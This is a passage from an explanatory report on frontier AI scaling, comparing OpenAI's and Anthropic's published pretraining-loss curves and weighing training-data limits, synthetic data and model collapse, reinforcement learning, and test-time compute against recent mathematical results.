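
Pachocki's post gives the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. A summary in Chinese, 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level:

- At about 0.99, GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation.
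- At about 0.91, GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps, which prepared the way for OpenAI's reasoning models.
- Below 0.8, models made transformative gains in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics.
- At about 0.76, they began to solve one long-standing open problem in mathematics after another.
- Between 0.68 and 0.70, Pachocki expects further new abilities, which nobody yet knows how to test.

A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%.

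Most of the fall in loss is recent. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for that ratio is about 4 to 10, according to a report in Chinese, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The same report gives a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model from November. OpenAI's internal models would enter the range from 0.70 to 0.68 early in 2027 at the new pace, or in 2028 or 2029 at the old one.

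Anthropic answered on 4 December, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 study of scaling laws, published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Each company uses its own data and units, so only the curves' shapes are comparable. 机器之心 reads Anthropic's values as 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and 0.225 for an internal model in November.

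On these figures, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between Claude 1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 0.043 a year between Mythos Preview and the internal model of November. Its pretraining progress has therefore sped up, perhaps by a factor of two, but far less abruptly than OpenAI's.

### Why OpenAI's loss fell so quickly

Under a power law, steady growth in compute would produce a curve that gradually flattens. OpenAI's curve steepened instead, and there are several possible explanations.

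In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) thinks the answer is mostly known. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could apply all of that research to a stock of chips that had grown over the same period, and make one or more larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 are long enough for this, since outsiders usually estimate that a company's biggest runs take three or four months. The hardware timing also fits, because a forum comment under *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had expected the first one-gigawatt campuses for a single AI company, such as Stargate Abilene, in 2026.

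A rough calculation supports this account. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. Nobody knows the floor for OpenAI's code, but if the refitted formula's exponents carry over from web text to code, the fall required about 12 times as much effective compute with a floor of 0.5, and about 35 times as much with a floor of 0.6. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it grew about 300-fold over the period. On these assumptions, ordinary progress could account for the whole fall, though it is unusual that so much of it came in a single year. With a floor of 0.7, ordinary progress would not be enough, because the fall would have required almost 900 times as much effective compute, but Pachocki evidently expects models to get below 0.7.

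AI-assisted research would be a more important explanation, because it might sustain or increase the new pace. AI already contributes ideas for pretraining algorithms at OpenAI, according to 杨's summary of Pachocki's post, and this may well have helped. But Anthropic's researchers also have very capable AI assistants, and Anthropic's loss did not fall in the same way, so AI assistance is unlikely to explain a sevenfold change on its own.

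The causes of speed-ups in broader measures of ability are also unclear. nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on one capability index each sped up only once, to about twice their earlier rate, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, that would produce this pattern without any help from AI systems doing research. Another forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, lists hiring among the possible causes and quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration.

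The fall could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, a set of notes, warns that changing the vocabulary alone can lower a model's perplexity. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The published figures would then understate progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more sudden, though a tokenizer change in 2024 cannot have caused the 2026 fall itself.

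The test set is a more plausible source of error for the recent models. It is small, as OpenAI acknowledges, and consists of one company's code. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, loss on this test would improve more than loss on other text. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts. Results on several kinds of text would help settle this. For now, the best explanation seems to be that delayed research and a catch-up in compute caused most of the fall, AI contributed some of it, and the test may have exaggerated it.

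### From loss to ability

Even a perfect forecast of loss would not be enough to predict what a model could do. The table below, with figures from 机器之心, lists pretraining loss alongside scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Losses can be compared only between models from the same company. Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so the scores may slightly favour Claude.

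| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but was less capable. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. Reinforcement learning also complicates Pachocki's list, because the models that solved open problems at a loss of about 0.76 had been through a great deal of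 it.

There is also a mismatch in the other direction, as OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 but its capability scores did not speed up to match. In a lightly reviewed research note, METR suggests that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from writing more output, such as by reasoning at length before answering, a benefit that base-model loss does not measure (reported in Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

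Averaging is also part of the problem. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a difficult mathematical insight, and the probability a model gives that token rises from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by less than 0.004, but the model has gained an important ability. Slightly better guesses about code formatting could lower the loss by just as much. As a model nears the floor, easy gains like better formatting presumably run out, and more of the remaining improvement must come from difficult tokens. That would fit Pachocki's view that small reductions in loss near the floor can bring large gains in intelligence, but the location of the floor is unknown.

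Researchers have argued for years about whether models gain abilities suddenly as they grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks, such as multi-digit arithmetic, on which small models performed at about chance level and larger ones did much better. It called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) replied that many of the jumps came from the choice of metric, which can make steady improvement on each token look like a sudden leap on the whole task. If an answer has ten tokens and all of them must be right, a model that gets each token right 50% of the time succeeds on 0.1% of questions. At 80% per token it succeeds on 11%, and at 95% on 60%.

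Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about many of the benchmarks. But much of the work people want from AI, such as writing a proof, fails if one step is wrong, so the unforgiving metric is the relevant one. A smoother metric can also help with forecasting only if researchers already have a test for the ability and know how well a model must do on it to be useful. For the abilities on OpenAI's curve, nobody had both. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki likewise expected new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70 without identifying any of them.

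## Training data: how much exists and what can replace it

Pretraining needs text as well as chips. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the one-gigawatt run needs 120 trillion tokens. The number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times as much compute needs ten times as many, or 1,200 trillion. The world probably does not have that much good public text, so developers will eventually have to get more out of the text they have or train on something else.

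### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) made the best-known estimate in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from Epoch AI. They put the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens and predicted that developers would use it up by 2024. That year, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, and Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) published a new version of the study with a much higher estimate. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than curated books and papers, and that models can learn from the same text more than once.

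The new estimate starts from the size of Google's index, which is about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes:

250×10^9 × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues' median estimate is 510 trillion tokens. The table lists this with their other estimates, counting each image or second of video as 30 tokens.

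| Source | Tokens (trillions) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 | 100–260 |
| Web pages that search engines index | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| All text online, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |
| Images online | 300 | not given |
| Video online | 1,350 | not given |

Much of the text is spam, boilerplate or repetition. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use 10–40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making the model much worse. That is roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens of the indexed web. After accounting for training on the same text more than once, they estimated the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected training runs to reach that size between 2026 and 2032. Researchers still rely on these figures, and the stock has probably not changed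 much, since Villalobos and colleagues expected it to grow by no more than 10% a year.

The one-gigawatt run fits within the effective stock, but the hundredfold run would need four times that stock. The shortage could come much earlier because developers often train smaller models on more data. At the extreme described in the last section, the one-gigawatt run would use 1,200 trillion tokens.

### Better filters, or none

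Choosing text well has been one of the main sources of progress in pretraining. Patel and Han traced a 12-fold efficiency gain to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model recipes, and much of the gain from data came from better text selection. The earliest dataset they compared, from 2019, had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole internet, and their makers trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. The gains from data and recipes were mostly independent, so a developer using an old recipe could still have had most of the gain from new data.

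Better data may matter less for large models. Patel and Han warn that small models like theirs have little capacity to waste on poor text, while large ones may be able to train on almost any text and still learn what is useful.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this idea directly. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five common filters, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. The unfiltered text produced the worst models when little compute was used, but the best when models had at least 330 million parameters and enough training. Even web pages with their words in random order eventually helped, presumably because a model can still learn which words tend to occur together.

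Mohri and colleagues project that training on all of their 240-trillion-token collection would overtake training on the 13% that a standard filter keeps at around 10^30 FLOP. The hundredfold run, at 4×10^29 FLOP, falls a little short of that, so some filtering would probably still help. But strict filtering may become wasteful at far lower levels of compute. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that models trained only on the best tier of text got worse beyond about 10^21 FLOP. Models did better when the researchers kept the lower tiers and labelled each document with its quality.

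The projection to 10^30 is a long extrapolation, since the largest sample had 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues also distinguish junk from falsehood. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will presumably learn it, whatever the model's size. In a small check of Common Crawl, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the correct answers to exam questions as contradicting them.

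### Several passes over the same text

A developer can also train on the same text repeatedly. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on repeated and on fresh text. A token on its second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one, and further passes were worth less. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes at up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

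Suppose a developer has 100 trillion good tokens and trains on them five times. The 400 trillion repeated tokens are worth about 200 trillion fresh ones, so the total is equivalent to about 300 trillion fresh tokens, which happens to match Epoch's effective stock.

Chai and Xiong also predict that a developer with a fixed amount of text should increase the model's size and the number of passes together, and that loss stops improving at about the same five passes. For 100 trillion tokens, that would mean a model of 25 trillion parameters and a run of about 7.5×10^28 FLOP. This is 19 times the one-gigawatt run but less than half the 2×10^29 FLOP that Epoch thought feasible by 2030. With 50 to 200 trillion good tokens, the limit would be between 2×10^28 and 3×10^29 FLOP. The rule comes from models tens of thousands of times smaller, so even this wide range could be wrong.

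Smaller models trained for longer would lose less from repeated data. The extreme version of the one-gigawatt run uses about 2,000 tokens per parameter and would need 12 passes over 100 trillion tokens. If Chai and Xiong's trend continues that far, repeated tokens would still be worth more than half as much as fresh ones.

Too many passes over the same text do harm, because the model begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, and its loss fell at first and then began to rise. Some techniques partly remedy this. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues reduced the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 by using much stronger weight decay, which makes memorising harder by continually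 pulling the model's parameters towards zero. Also hiding random words in the input helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. These models had extremely little data, with fewer tokens than parameters, so a frontier developer would probably gain less.

With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train repeatedly on filtered text or use more unfiltered text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that small German-language models learned more from many passes over a carefully filtered dataset than from fresh, unfiltered text. Mohri and colleagues also found that filtered text works better until compute is plentiful, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

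### Video, private messages and paid writers

Video is the largest alternative in the table. Its 1,350 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 1.4 million years of footage at 30 tokens per second, would nominally cover the hundredfold run. But a language model may learn far less from a second of video than from 30 tokens of prose, and Villalobos and colleagues concluded that the stocks of images and video are too small to prevent a bottleneck. Mixing other media with text seems to help somewhat. Scientific data such as genomes exist in far larger quantities, but it is unclear how much a model could learn from them about anything else.

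Social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding this private text would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand for data was growing so quickly. Using the text would also violate users' privacy, and it is split among competing companies.

Paying people to write more text is possible but expensive. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying for new writing might make sense for small amounts of expert material, but hardly for general pretraining.

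### Synthetic data

Models can write far more cheaply than people. In 2024 OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day, or about 45 trillion tokens a year. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that the company had experimented with large amounts of synthetic data. But he thought it would be strange if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in, according to Fortune (2024).

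Adding text rewritten by a model to ordinary web text can speed up training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on web pages, rephrased web pages, generated textbooks and mixtures of these. With larger data budgets, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, and generated textbooks alone were clearly worse.

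It is unclear how much of this gain would carry over to frontier models. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters, and high shares of synthetic text worked less well for larger models. The web pages were also unfiltered, so part of the gain probably came from the rephrasing removing low-quality text, as a filter would. A developer who already has a well-filtered dataset should expect a smaller improvement.

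### When models collapse

The most familiar objection to synthetic data is model collapse, the gradual degradation of models when each generation is trained on the output of the one before (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*).

When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare facts disappear first. Suppose a model writes M documents, and an unusual fact has a 1/M chance of appearing in each. The chance that it appears in none of them is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37% when M is large. The next model's training data then contains no evidence of the fact, so that model is unlikely to produce it and later generations cannot recover it. In simple mathematical models, this loss continues until every output is the same. Imperfect training adds errors that also accumulate.

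Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset and repeated the process. Later generations were worse at predicting real articles and sometimes produced text that the first model would almost never have produced. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance degraded only slightly.

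A developer has no reason to throw away the original data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues trained successive small language models on children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when the latest model's output replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they added that output to the original data and all earlier output.

They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the dataset at generation i, so it moves the model about 1/i as far and adds about 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the total error stays bounded. Growing the dataset at the same rate with only synthetic data slows the growth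 in error but does not bound it.

Theorists have not settled how much synthetic data is safe. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that a share of synthetic data as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. It also constructs artificial cases where collapse happens very quickly.

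Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) identifies eight definitions in the literature. Under some of them, a model has collapsed only if its error grows without limit, while under another it has collapsed if additional data no longer helps as much as it should. The paper argues that the most alarming predictions assume developers delete their real data, but it treats the loss of rare material as a serious concern. Rare material matters for scaling pretraining much further because, once a model's prediction error is near the lowest achievable level, most of what remains to be learned is probably rare or difficult.

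Even if synthetic text doesn't cause model collapse, it is of little use to a developer who needs ten times as much data unless it also improves the model.

### Why checking adds information

Text that a model generates unaided contains nothing about the world that the model did not already have, but checking the text can add information. A developer can therefore turn compute into training data by generating many attempts at a problem and keeping those that pass a check. Suppose a model can prove a certain kind of theorem in 1% of its attempts, and a proof checker accepts ten of 1,000 attempts. The model wrote those ten proofs but could not reliably tell them from the other 990 attempts. The checker supplies that information, about 6.6 bits (log₂ 100) per accepted proof. A new model trained on the ten should succeed more often than the old one, whereas a model trained on all 1,000 would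 at best match the old success rate.

In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) used 500 real images to train a model that draws handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. When a verifier discarded the poor images, the digits became about as clear as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images, but without the verifier they degenerated.

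The verifier also limits how much retraining can improve a model. Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining converges on the verifier's own estimate, so the gains level off or reverse if the verifier is biased. A model can sometimes verify its own outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), Llama 2 selected among its own outputs, and the model trained on that selection performed better than the original. A model for mathematical problems did not improve in a similar test.

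Synthetic training data is easy to check in mathematics, programming and games. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for instance, learned entirely from synthetic geometry problems. A synthetic historical argument or business plan is much harder to check. Reinforcement learning also relies on checking, using practice tasks with automatic scoring.

### A wall or a cost?

A shortage of data has not stopped progress so far. Under the 20-to-1 rule, a run the size of Grok 4's needs only about 40 trillion tokens. OpenAI's and Anthropic's pretraining losses both fell faster in 2026 than before.

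A data shortage would probably slow progress only gradually at first. Suppose the hundredfold run had only 300 trillion tokens and spent its spare compute on a larger model. Under the refitted formula from the last section, it would reach the same loss as a balanced run of about 2.8×10^29 FLOP, so the shortage would waste roughly 30% of its compute. Villalobos and colleagues found in a similar calculation that developers could gain the equivalent of up to 100 times more compute by enlarging models on a fixed dataset, after which progress would level off.

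Both calculations are probably optimistic. The formula applies the same penalty for scarce data to models of every size, but Xu and colleagues found that the penalty grows with model size. If Chai and Xiong's rule also holds for very large models, a developer with only filtered public text and a standard training recipe would see improvement nearly stop before the hundredfold run.

Few developers would restrict themselves like that, though. Looser filters might increase the stock several-fold, and five passes over Mohri and colleagues' entire collection would supply 1,200 trillion tokens, though the repeated ones might be worth only half as much. Rephrased and checked synthetic data could add more. Genewein and colleagues think that data AI systems generate by acting in simulations and the real world may make up for a shortage relatively smoothly. On balance, the need for data looks likely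 to make this approach more expensive rather than stop it, at least up to the scale of the hundredfold run. Most of the extra expense would be for compute, but in fields where no program can recognise a good answer, developers would also have to pay people to judge the results.

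## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can check a model's attempts to produce better training text, or they can use the scores to adjust the model directly, which is called reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference between the chatbots of 2024 and systems that prove new theorems. It has also made it worthwhile to let a model reason for minutes or hours before it answers. It is unclear how much either method can improve performance on work that nobody can easily score.

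### One training step

A developer starts with a set of problems and a verifier, such as a program that compares the model's final answer with the correct one. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 48 mathematics problems in each training step. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per attempt, and the verifier scored all 768 attempts.

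Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group spread

The spread is the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the spread is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. The advantages are:

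right: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73  wrong: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the two right attempts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely, in proportion to each attempt's advantage. It also limits how far one step can shift the probabilities. If only one attempt had been right, its advantage would have been 2.65, so the algorithm reinforces rare successes more strongly.

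This method gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so if a model reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, the update reinforces the mistake too. Over many attempts this should mostly average out, because mistakes are more common in attempts that fail.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group doesn't change the model. Khatri and colleagues' final recipe filters such groups out. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6% of groups of 16, compared with 15% for a model that solves it once in 100. Pretraining therefore has to make the model good enough to succeed occasionally, and developers have to keep finding harder problems as it improves.

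Even a useful group of attempts gives the model little information for the compute used, because a pass or fail carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

### Spending more compute on each answer

Developers can also improve a trained model's results by using more compute while it answers, which is called test-time compute. The simplest way is to let the model write out more reasoning, so that it can try an approach, notice an error and start again. Ord compared a base model with the reasoning model made from it. Reinforcement learning helped somewhat even when the reasoning stayed the same length, but most of the gain came from enabling the model to make good use of about 30 times as much reasoning.

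Another way is to make many attempts. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The developer then needs a way to pick out the right one. A proof checker can do this reliably. Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer, but this fails when the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the answer right. A search also scores partial solutions and continues only with the promising ones, so it depends even more on accurate scores.

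Ord finds that using 100 times as much compute for reasoning commonly raises a model's score on a benchmark from about 20% to 80%, although some models level off earlier. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, the time models spent reasoning about mathematics grew from about six seconds to about 100 minutes over roughly the year to mid-2025.

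Developers can then train the model on its successful attempts, as they do with checked synthetic data. If that raised the success rate in the example above from 2% to 20%, the model might solve related problems once in 100 attempts instead of once in 1,000, and developers could repeat the process on those. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way in 2017. A search found better moves than its neural network would have chosen alone, and the network learned to predict them. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that reasoning models already help to create or select training data for their successors.

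Longer reasoning raises the cost of every answer. Thirty times as much reasoning makes each answer about 30 times as expensive, whereas Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. Falling prices offset some of the cost of longer reasoning. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen 5- to 13-fold a year. If that continues, a result that costs 100 times too much today would become affordable in about two or three years.

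### How the gains scale

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with compute. They found that a model's pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 91% of that gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times, so further training on the same problems soon adds little.

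Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve's ceiling depended on the training recipe, and some recipes that did better in short runs did worse in long ones.

One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The chips that generate attempts and the chips that update the model run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduces this mismatch. According to a survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a much bigger model in the same study also overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

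The ceiling therefore belongs to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, and developers can change all of these.

Ord is more pessimistic about how much compute reinforcement learning requires. In OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised the score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the compute used for reasoning raised it from about 20% to 80%. At those rates, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much reasoning. OpenAI's later chart for o3 is consistent with this: scores rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Using a rougher chain of estimates, Ord calculates that a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold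 increase.

Early increases in reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because it began as a tiny share. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 (from 1 + 1 to 1 + 10). xAI indicated in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point, and Ord concluded that October that the gains available for little extra compute were nearly over.

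Researchers still disagree about the shape of the curve. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler rule, under which each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the early results almost perfectly. When the team extended training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the simpler rule, while one trained on mathematics and programming began to level off. Forecasts were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

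Cheng and colleagues also prove, for a simplified model of training, that both formulas are good approximations over a short range, so a close fit is weak evidence about what another thousandfold increase would do. Ord's data cover a much wider range, but they come from one company's charts and mostly from one kind of exam.

Ord may be right about the cost of scaling reinforcement learning alone, but developers rarely scale it alone. In 2026 they also improved their base models, their training recipes and the problems they train on. OpenAI's best capability score rose from 149 for o3 to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but nobody outside the company can say how much of that rise came from reinforcement learning.

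### Evidence from benchmarks and mathematics

Comparing GPT-4o with o3 shows somewhat more clearly what reinforcement learning adds. Their pretraining losses were almost the same, but o3 scored 22 points higher on the capability index.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same effect across many models. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, was the best fit overall on three of the measures: Epoch's general index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's time horizon (how long people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time). On these three measures, reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

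The study cannot separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of longer reasoning, because developers introduced both over the same few months. The three measures also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for such conditions. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

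AI models have become much better at mathematics since mid-2025. That July, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research problems from a project called First Proof and judged that at least five of its proofs were probably right. In June, the best model solved six or seven of a second set of ten (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, all found by a model using about $2,000 worth of tokens in total.

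On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It had given its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI lists 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. One paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how regularly prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Nobody had previously proved this for any bound below 1.

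*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of these results came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, by contrast, needed a huge team of agents. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000 per result. The zeta-function proof was an exception and probably took far more compute.

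Reinforcement learning cannot account for all of the results, since OpenAI's pretraining loss also fell sharply in 2026. Still, the results show that these methods together can produce new knowledge at a modest price, at least in a field where correct answers are unusually well defined.

### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce. They compare the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt with the share it solves at least once in many attempts. If training adds new abilities, both shares should rise.

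When Cheng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, the most common result was a higher score with one attempt but a lower score with 1,024. Suppose a base model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. With 1,024 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the chance to 50% on one problem but lowers it to zero on the other, the average score for a single attempt rises from 1% to 25%, but the model can now solve only one of the problems.

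Training also narrowed the range of methods. Cheng and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions and counted the distinct strategies. The average fell from 3.24 per question before training to 2.66 after. However, 12.7% of the answers after training used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. The base model might have used some of those strategies in a larger sample, so this doesn't prove that training created them.

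The distinction may matter less than it seems, because gains at each step compound over a long task, just as they do over the tokens of an answer. On a 20-step task, raising a model's reliability from 50% to 95% per step raises its success rate from about one in a million to 36%. The model has no new skill at any single step, but it can now sometimes complete a task that it almost always failed before.

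New mathematics can also come from combining known methods. According to Leech and colleagues, the zeta-function paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. A model can evidently achieve a lot by making better use of abilities it already has, although some problems may need an idea that the base model would not produce in any feasible number of attempts.

### Does the skill spread?

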